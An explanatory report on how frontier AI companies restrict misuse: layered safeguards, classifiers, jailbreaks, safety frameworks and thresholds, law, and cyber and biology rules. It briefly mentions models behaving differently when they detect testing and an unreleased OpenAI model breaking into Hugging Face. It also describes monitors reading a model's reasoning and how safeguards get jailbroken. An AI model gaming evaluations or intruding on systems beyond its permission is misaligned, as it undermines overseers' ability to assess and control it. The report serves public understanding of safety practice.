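# Misuse safeguards in frontier AI products: the dangers companies name, how they restrict outputs, and what open models change

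## How a company can limit what its AI produces

Misuse safeguards are measures that make an AI model harder to use for harm. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), worry most about their models helping with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. To prevent this, they change the model itself and also use automated filters, identity checks and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. None of these safeguards works every time, and most also get in the way of people with good reasons to ask.

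That second difficulty comes from *dual use*, which means that the same knowledge or help can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic's post about its Claude Fable 5 model, gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Removing all knowledge of venom from a model would also remove some of its knowledge of pharmacology.

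Companies therefore ask how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which the field calls *uplift*. A chatbot gives a cook no uplift by stating the boiling point of water, which is in any cookbook, but it may give some by working out why the cook's bread keeps collapsing. Uplift can also change over time. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic imagines a model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The model would have given an attacker uplift then, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same output gives none today because every security scanner detects it.

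### The path of one request

Suppose a student asks a chatbot on a company's website how chemists turned snake venom into a blood-pressure drug. The model is *hosted*, meaning it runs on servers its provider controls, so the question and the answer both pass through those servers. The provider has several chances to intervene, the first long before the student types anything.

Developers can remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from, using keyword filters or classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that sort text into permitted and restricted. According to a June 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a model can still assemble a worrying ability from sources that each look harmless, and removing all dual-use science would badly damage the model for medicine and security work. A filter that kept the model useful for medicine would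 probably leave in the pharmacology of venom, for example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, says that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

The next method is training the model to decline requests. After a model has learned from its main body of text, developers train it further on sample answers, including refusals, and on ratings that people or other AI systems give to its output. The model then turns down some requests and may answer others with a *safe completion*, which helps as far as the company's policy allows and leaves out the dangerous part. The weakness of this training, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that it changes surface behaviour but not the underlying capabilities, so the knowledge is still in the model.

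A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a museum's chatbot might be instructed to discuss only the museum. A visitor who finds a wording that makes it write limericks about football has jailbroken it, though harmlessly. A jailbreak is universal if the same wording works for every forbidden subject.

A provider that expects some jailbreaks to succeed will also screen the traffic. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers run on every request to Fable 5. They also check everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. By default, the system then re-runs the request on a less capable model, which is called *fallback*, and tells the user which model answered. If the user has turned switching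 off, a block pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes adding instructions in the background to steer an answer away from harms such as spam or malware, and stopping the answer altogether in a narrow set of cases.

Anthropic first set Fable 5's classifiers to block almost all biology queries, so the student's question about venom would very likely have gone to the weaker model. That would have been a *false positive*, meaning a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. (When the model itself declines a harmless request, the usual word is overrefusal.) Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives as a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the band. Educational questions about biology should now mostly pass, so the student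 will probably get an answer from Fable 5. Toxicology requests that the company counts as dual use still go to the weaker model, so a professional toxicologist may not get an answer from Fable 5.

A provider can loosen or tighten its restrictions depending on who is asking. Under *trusted access*, it loosens them for users it has vetted, such as medical researchers who study pathogens. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At launch, OpenAI kept the model's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. A July 2025 Frontier Model Forum brief on biological misuse notes that people can pass identity checks with stolen identities, and that the checks may shut out legitimate users who want to stay anonymous.

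Finally, a company can review how people use its model after the model has answered. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, because some misuse is visible only in aggregate. It can warn the user or close the account. Google Cloud runs automated tools over logged prompts from business customers. Authorised employees may then assess what the tools flag, contact the customer, and suspend or end access if the problem continues. This kind of review comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it may prevent later ones. It also means that a company keeps records of what people typed and that employees sometimes read them.

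*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts current practice in much the same way. It groups data filtering and later training as model safeguards, and monitoring and access control as product safeguards. It also adds testing before release, which blocks nothing by itself but informs how strict the other safeguards should be.

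### Why companies stack imperfect layers

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. It has long been used in nuclear safety and computer security. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) says these fields have three things in common with frontier AI: failure is costly, the systems are complex, and nobody knows exactly what threats to expect. Each safeguard is usually pictured as a slice of Swiss cheese, and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. Public health combines vaccines, masks and hand-washing on the same principle.

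How much protection a company gains by combining safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safeguard that fails 1 time in 100 with ten weaker ones that each fail 1 time in 10, where harm occurs only if all ten fail together. If the ten fail independently, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they always fail on the same occasions, it is 1 in 10, which is ten times worse than with the single good safeguard. The paper covers techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm, whoever is using them, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse filters.

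Real safeguards fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. The chance that two layers both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has*. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If they are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both. If half of the requests that get past the first also get past the second, 5% do, because the second filter stops only half of the harmful requests that reach it, compared with 90% when tested alone.

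The safeguards in an AI product probably share some weaknesses. Refusal training and classifiers both work from text, so both struggle with a request whose purpose is unclear. Anthropic builds many of its classifiers out of Claude models, and a blind spot in Claude could plausibly carry over to them. Attackers can also keep trying until something works and then use it again. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that even several layers of safeguards can fail against attacks designed to break each one.

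So a mediocre safeguard that fails for different reasons than the existing ones can add more protection than a better one that duplicates them. An identity check doesn't depend on how a request is worded, and account review can draw on weeks of activity where a filter may see only a single message. For the same reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both individually and together, since safeguards that work properly alone can still leave a gap in combination.

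### What changes when anyone can download the model

Everything so far assumes that the provider runs the model. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its weights (the trained numerical parameters that produce its answers) are public. A clinic that drafts letters with a chatbot on a company's website is using a hosted model. For privacy, it could instead download an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or one of Meta's Llama models, and run it on its own computer so that patient records never leave the building. Open weights also let people adapt a model to languages that the big companies neglect, and let outside researchers examine it closely.

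The price is that most of the layers stay behind on the provider's servers.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | In force | Still in force, though users can train missing knowledge back in |
| Training to decline | In force | Present at first; users can train it away |
| Screening of requests and answers | Runs on the provider's servers | Gone, unless whoever runs the model adds a filter |
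| Access levels | Provider decides who gets what | Gone; a licence can forbid a use but cannot block it |
| Account review and bans | Provider can see misuse and cut it off | Gone |
| Later fixes | Reach every user | Reach only those who install them |

Release is also permanent, because copies that people have saved stay in circulation even if a hosting site such as Hugging Face takes the model down. Takedowns do deter casual misusers. Thieves who stole a closed model's weights would have much the same freedom, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the security of weights as part of the same problem. It reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

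People who download an open model get only the safeguards built into its weights, so its developer has to rely on filtering the training data and on training the model to resist tampering. Developers publish little about either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveyed model documentation and found that developers generally did not report on tamper-resistance or on tests of tampering.

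### From GPT-2 to the first safety frameworks

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than today's commercial models. It published only a small version at first, citing misuse risks such as fake news, spam and impersonation. Larger versions followed over the next few months, and the full model came out that November. OpenAI staged this release by model size, but staged release now more often means giving progressively wider groups of users access to the same model.

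Once companies began selling access to models on their own servers, they could filter outputs and monitor use as well as withhold models. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GovAI post written when GPT-4 was a leading model, lists the methods of the time. Filters checked requests and answers. Some systems produced several drafts, scored them automatically and showed only the best. OpenAI removed sexual and violent content from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 3. Users whose requests kept triggering a filter might get a warning or a ban. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023 and cut rule-breaking responses by 82%, but users jailbroke the model within 24 hours.

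In 2023 companies began to write down what they would do about catastrophic misuse. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. These documents set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish such frameworks, and by November 2025 Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one.

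### What each kind of evidence can show

A framework or usage policy is good evidence of what a company has decided to block, but poor evidence that the block works. Outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies keep to their frameworks. Tests of a model without its refusal training estimate what a user might gain if every safeguard failed. They can overstate or understate that gain, because a test never exactly matches the real task and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

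Experiments on refusal training or on classifiers can measure how many harmful requests a single layer misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. In adversarial testing, a successful jailbreak proves that a hole exists, and the hours spent finding it give a rough idea of the effort an attacker would need. Failing to find one proves much less, especially if the testers had little time or limited access.

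Records from products in use are the only one of these sources that covers real users at scale, but they contain only the misuse that somebody noticed. A low count may mean that few people tried, or that the monitoring missed them. A single documented case can show in detail how a safeguard failed or how a government reacted, but not how often that happens. Researchers can tamper with open-weight models themselves and measure what that requires. Comparisons of open and closed models help show how long a restriction can delay access to an ability, since blocking it on a hosted model keeps it scarce only until a downloadable model has it too.

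## Company documents: the dangers named and the thresholds set

The large AI companies publish two kinds of rules about misuse. Usage policies list what customers may not do with a company's models. The bans mostly concern everyday harms: child sexual abuse, fraud, harassment, encouragement of self-harm, election interference and violence. Frontier safety frameworks describe what the company itself will do if a model becomes able to help someone cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic.

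A subject such as cybercrime can fall under both the usage policy and the framework. A customer who uses a chatbot to write emails that trick pensioners into giving away their passwords breaks the usage policy, and the company may close the account. The framework applies instead when a model could break into many well-defended systems without human help, and the company must then decide whether it can release the model at all.

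Everyday harms have no such thresholds. Chatbots have been able to write a threatening letter for years, so there is no new ability to wait for, and companies test how a model behaves instead. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Beforehand it tested how the model handled child safety, suicide, eating disorders and elections, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, risks and safeguards.)

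| Company | Everyday harms in its usage rules | Catastrophic dangers in its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sexual abuse of children, fraud, harassment, encouragement of self-harm, election interference, violence | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
| OpenAI | Much the same list | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
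| Google, including Google DeepMind | Much the same list | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misaligned AI |
| xAI, the maker of Grok (2025 texts) | Sexual exploitation of children, fraud, serious harm to human life | Weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control over AI |

In its 2025 framework, xAI set a threshold for a model's behaviour, while the other three companies set thresholds for its abilities. Before release, an xAI model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests that the company restricts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including all four of these companies as well as Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. In their 2025 frameworks, Microsoft and Amazon covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and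 AI that can act or do research on its own. Meta covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

### Why the catastrophic lists are short

OpenAI explains most clearly how it decides which dangers to list. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that shut down one hospital's computers for a month would probably fall well short of that threshold. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with harms below it.

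OpenAI sets a threshold for a severe harm only if it meets four other conditions. OpenAI must be able to describe a plausible route from the model to the harm, and to measure the ability involved. The harm must not have been possible with the tools available in about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to put right. Nuclear and radiological weapons don't yet meet all these conditions, so OpenAI studies them as a "research category" without setting a threshold.

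The conditions also make it hard to include damage that builds up slowly, such as a loss of trust in the news. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other rules. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), by contrast, includes harmful manipulation, which the company defines as the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could reasonably lead to large-scale harm.

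### Where the thresholds lie

The table below lists the levels that concern misuse. OpenAI's levels come from its April 2025 text, which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting.

| Level | A model reaches it if it can | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential | Screens traffic with classifiers, exempts trusted users, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, tracks threats, protects the weights |
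| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need in order to develop and use a new weapon of this kind | Applies protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses; advises policymakers on spotting the likeliest threats early |
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Give people with a basic relevant background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, towards a known threat | Secures the model; adds misuse safeguards before outside release |
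| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the making of a biological threat with no human involved | Halts further development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | As for High above, plus safeguards against misbehaviour by the model in large-scale internal use |
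| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and run new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Halts further development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google Tracked Capability Level | Pose a significant risk at a lower level of ability than Critical | Adds safeguards in proportion and assesses the risk that remains |
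| Google Critical Capability Level | Do the minimum needed for severe harm by a foreseeable route, if nothing stood in the way | As for Tracked, with a written safety case for the remaining risk |

The system card uses the names CB-1 and CB-2 for what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls non-novel and novel weapons production. At CB-1, Anthropic worries about someone with a modest education who wants to copy a known weapon. At CB-2, it worries about a programme with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs that wants to make a new weapon, one that could cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Such a team can hire plenty of competent scientists, but perhaps only a few hundred people in the world could lead the work. The question is whether the model could do the job of the specialist the team fails to recruit.

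OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology divide the field in a similar way. Both companies also compare what people can do with a model to what they could do before it existed. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, and for CB-2 Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If they compared each model with its immediate predecessor, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model crossing the threshold.

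A company can act before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, but treated it as though it had. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but still applied the wider biology restrictions it had introduced for an earlier model. In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that the CB-2 judgement depends mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model.

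Google builds in a safety margin differently. It identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need. It then sets an "alert threshold" below each Critical level, so that staff can investigate before a model reaches that level. In April 2026 it added the Tracked levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. For misuse, these cover CBRN weapons but not cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, which still have only Critical levels.

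Google may release a model that reaches one of its levels after deciding that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model, and what rival models can already do, and it acknowledges that such decisions often involve some subjective judgement. Google requires these misuse safeguards for external release but not for internal use.

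### The first test of a Critical threshold

OpenAI's rule for Critical models is stricter as written, since it applies during development, and in August 2026 the company had to interpret that rule. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an upcoming model. Earlier models had reached only High.

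Under the framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It had not specified them when it published the 2025 version, so it had to write the standard while already working on a model that might need it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, listed the missing response to Critical abilities among its concerns.

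OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It moved higher-capability work into isolated test environments, restricted network access and strengthened the protection of the model's weights. It also set up monitors that read Astra's reasoning and could interrupt risky actions.

Eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of such training on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some research also remained paused. OpenAI was also responding to another incident, in which a different unreleased model of its own broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site.

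It is debatable whether this amounted to the promised halt. OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it could argue that it was specifying the safeguards as it went. A stricter reader would answer that a threshold is meant to settle such questions beforehand. The framework changed what OpenAI did and delayed its schedule somewhat, but the company later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with its strongest cyber abilities withheld.

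### What the documents leave out

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the company builds some of its strongest filters against cyber misuse. One possible argument for the omission is that a cyberattack alone would rarely be catastrophic enough to warrant one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he understands that argument but still finds the omission odd. Anthropic assesses cyber threats under a separate document, which it wrote to comply with the law.

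Even when a company lists a danger, its safeguards may have a narrow aim. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which are still the basis of its response to CB-1. At launch, Anthropic said the filters and monitoring were not meant to stop misuse outside the CBRN field, to stop jailbreaks that work only in particular cases, or to withhold single facts that are commonly available, such as the chemical formula of a known poison.

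These exclusions follow from the threat Anthropic had in mind. Someone trying to build a weapon would need help with a long series of steps. A trick that unlocks one answer would leave most of the work undone, but a universal jailbreak would let the person keep getting answers. It therefore makes sense to focus on preventing universal jailbreaks, even though a journalist who gets one alarming answer may conclude that the whole system has failed. The reasoning is weaker if an attacker can find and combine many small tricks, or if a capable person needs only one missing answer.

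For the same launch, Anthropic designed its controls against theft of the model's weights mainly to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, which left most state attackers out of scope. That month it also excluded sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explains in the policy's change log that the danger it saw at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. This reasoning may be right for known weapons, but a government that wanted to keep a stolen model for itself would be a different threat. Anthropic leaves the strictest standards for that case mostly to its recommendations for the whole industry.

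A company can also change what counts as crossing a threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2 "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Zvi objects that the new wording covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts, not other ways it could help. Under a narrow reading, greatly speeding up a team that already has its expert would not count.

### Safeguards that also protect the company

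Some of Anthropic's safeguards cover activities that few people would think of as dangerous, such as *distillation*. This means training a new model on many answers from an existing one, so that the new model picks up some of its abilities. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 mentions distillation attempts alongside cyber, biology and chemistry as things Anthropic's safeguards act against.

The developer has an obvious commercial interest in preventing distillation, because a rival could use it to copy expensive work cheaply. Preventing it may also benefit the public, since the copy may lack the original's filters, account checks or refusals. How much the public benefits depends on what the model can do. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a promise to defend its less capable models against distillation, on the grounds that they had not reached potentially harmful levels of ability.

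With Fable 5, Anthropic also limited the model's help with building other frontier models. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company justified the new limit on safety grounds, arguing that recent models can speed up AI development. Unlike the biology and cyber filters, this measure was meant to work without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the visible filters as frustrating but consistent, and calls the hidden one the damaging part of the release. Users who get a poor answer cannot tell whether the model failed or was restricted, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the restriction serves safety or competition.

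### What changed in version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, used if-then commitments to tie each threshold to a stricter set of safeguards. The 2024 version retained the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The 2025 version required ASL-3 protections before Anthropic could release a model that had crossed the next threshold. If Anthropic could not introduce them immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

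Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, split these promises into a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry list on its own. At CB-2, for example, Anthropic plans to widen its existing protections and advise policymakers. Its more demanding recommendation for the industry is that a developer make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

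Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold. Governments, especially the US federal government, had done less than the company hoped. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build, because the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

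These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If the most careful company stops work for a year and its rivals do not, customers move to the rivals' models, and the careful company loses the chance to do safety research on the most capable systems. The world may be no safer. The weakness of this argument is that every company can use it. If each developer points to the others, nobody has to stop, even when they all agree that the risk is too high.

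Anthropic tries to limit this problem by promising to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and it has fallen behind them. These promises cover only models that could largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so a model could reach CB-2 without triggering either one. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

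In exchange for the looser commitments, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which must assess the overall danger from its models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

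GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports and the roadmap but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance, it favors honesty about limits over commitments that a company would not keep.

Other companies had allowed themselves similar flexibility. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise. Google may also count a release as adding little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already available. A fourth company's release could therefore lead all three companies to weaken their safeguards.

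### Which promises the law enforces

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The law requires the largest frontier developers to publish an annual framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

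The law sets a lower bar for catastrophe than OpenAI does. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. But it lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A company may revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains any important change. The law holds the company to the framework it currently publishes but doesn't guarantee that the framework is strong.

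Because of this, it matters which document contains a promise. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and says that the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Both documents define CB-1 and CB-2, so Anthropic could not avoid those definitions by changing the voluntary policy alone. The compliance framework also includes cyber offence and nuclear threats, for which the voluntary policy has no thresholds. The roadmap and the promises about competitors belong to the voluntary policy, and SB 53 does not require companies to make promises of that kind.

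OpenAI made a similar split. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its regulatory duties on cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The list includes harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework about a year earlier. OpenAI says the new document applies the relevant parts of its existing approach to specific legal obligations and also covers incident response and advice from outside experts.

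The same four dangers appear in the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are legal requirements under the EU's AI Act. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, and companies that don't sign must show it by other means. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

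The chapter calls for a more structured framework than SB 53 does. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the chapter, with sections on how a company identifies and analyses risks, decides which are acceptable, estimates when its models will reach higher risk tiers and checks that its safeguards work. A company using the sample still has to fill in most of the content itself.

### Promises and practice

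When a company publishes a commitment, employees, regulators and journalists can check whether the company kept it and, if not, ask why. Companies sometimes admit that they fell short. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses had posed little risk.

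A more serious gap came to light in August 2026. For about eleven months after Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, its filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was not necessarily a breach, because the policy allowed lighter safeguards for sufficiently trusted users if Anthropic controlled and monitored their access. Still, few readers of the 2025 announcement would have guessed that there was such a large exception. It became public because Anthropic disclosed it in one of the risk reports it had promised to publish.

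Companies also judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group advises the company's leaders, who may reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision. About once a year Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the reviewers do not assess whether its conclusions were right.

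Outsiders have sometimes reviewed companies' conclusions too. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had published its risk report as promised and had given METR additional nonpublic material. METR concluded that the risk report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

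## Company documents: what is blocked, allowed or kept for verified users

A company that considers cyberattacks dangerous still has to decide what its filter should do when a programmer asks for help with a login page. It first has to divide cybersecurity into kinds of work and decide which ones it will help anyone with. Anthropic published such a division when it re-released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, with four categories ranging from work that mostly helps attackers to work that mostly helps defenders.

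| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; interfering with a power grid or water supply | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points; writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
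| Low-risk dual use | Listing the computers that an organisation exposes to the internet; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw; investigating a break-in | Allow, apart from occasional false positives |

The prohibited category includes some legal activities. For example, security teams regularly practise hiding from antivirus software to test their own alarms. Anthropic blocks help with this because real attackers often do the same thing and the possible harm is high.

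High-risk dual-use work looks the same whoever does it. A tester hired by a bank and a thief may both look for a way past the bank's login page. The tester has a contract, but the model cannot see it, and either person can claim to have permission. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, Anthropic found that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

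These categories cover only a fairly narrow definition of cybersecurity. An email that persuades someone to send money counts as fraud, and the cyber filters do not cover it unless it has another link to hacking, such as a malware attachment. They also do not cover cheating at video games or stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic has separate filters for some of these activities.

### Why finding a flaw is different from exploiting it

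Software companies cannot fix flaws they don't know about, so Anthropic never meant to block all searches for flaws, even though attackers search for them too. Like many security professionals, it believes that responsibly publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can repair it.

Attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from the patch that fixes it. A model that did this automatically could let them attack before many users had installed the patch, so Fable's filters block automatic exploit writing even for publicly known flaws.

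Anthropic also tried to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find. Once another such model can find the same kind of flaw, blocking Fable 5 protects nobody, and Anthropic would rather let defenders use it. The rule looks hard to apply, because a filter would have to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic set a limit that is easier to check. Anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but the filters still block the same search in compiled binaries, the finished programs that computers run. A company normally has the source code of its own products, while an outsider often has only the finished program.

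The test can be wrong in both directions. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program. Attackers can also read open-source code as easily as defenders can.

Anthropic's tests suggest that this second gap is tolerable. In one test, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 79% of attempts, about the same as Opus 5. In another, it turned known crashes in Firefox into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 would therefore make an attacker much better at exploiting flaws but only slightly better at finding them.

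Filters can interrupt work that the written categories allow. Anthropic lists it as benign to take malware apart to see how it works. But the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security professionals, warns that filters may interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models.

### Biology and chemistry

Requests in biology often describe a method that could be used to help or harm people. Scientists have to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it, and the developers of the drug captopril had to isolate toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with either method could come from a researcher or an attacker, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

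Security testers can at least get permission from the owner of the system they are testing, but a virus has no such owner, so no single permission would establish whether a biologist's request is legitimate.

Anthropic sets out its biology rules in what it calls the classifier's constitution, which separates restricted content from permitted content. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 can now explain a blood test and give doctors more help with clinical tasks, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

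OpenAI decides what to block based more on whether the work is a step toward a weapon than on its field of study. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains Astra not to help with high-risk work that is common in developing biological weapons, or with dual-use research on dangerous agents.

If a chemist asks for help designing a molecule to treat asthma, Anthropic's rules send the request to a weaker model, Opus 5, because it is molecular design. The chemist still gets an answer. OpenAI's rules would probably allow the request, since the project has no obvious connection to a dangerous agent. But when a request does break OpenAI's rules, Astra declines it or leaves out the dangerous part.

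These rules are too general for scientists to predict every decision, and they are vague because the details could be dangerous to share. OpenAI, for example, wrote detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker, to test whether its safeguards cover the whole path to a weapon. It showed them to a few trusted outsiders but did not publish them because of that danger.

In 2025, Anthropic was trying to make its biology filters "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. A year later, it launched Fable 5 with much broader filters because the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

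That decision limited what researchers in these fields could do. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, which is the first step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10–15%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Drug developers who had only Fable could not use that ability. In August 2026, Anthropic invited researchers to apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but kept those in biology and chemistry on the weaker Opus models for the time being (*Expanding support for scientists*).

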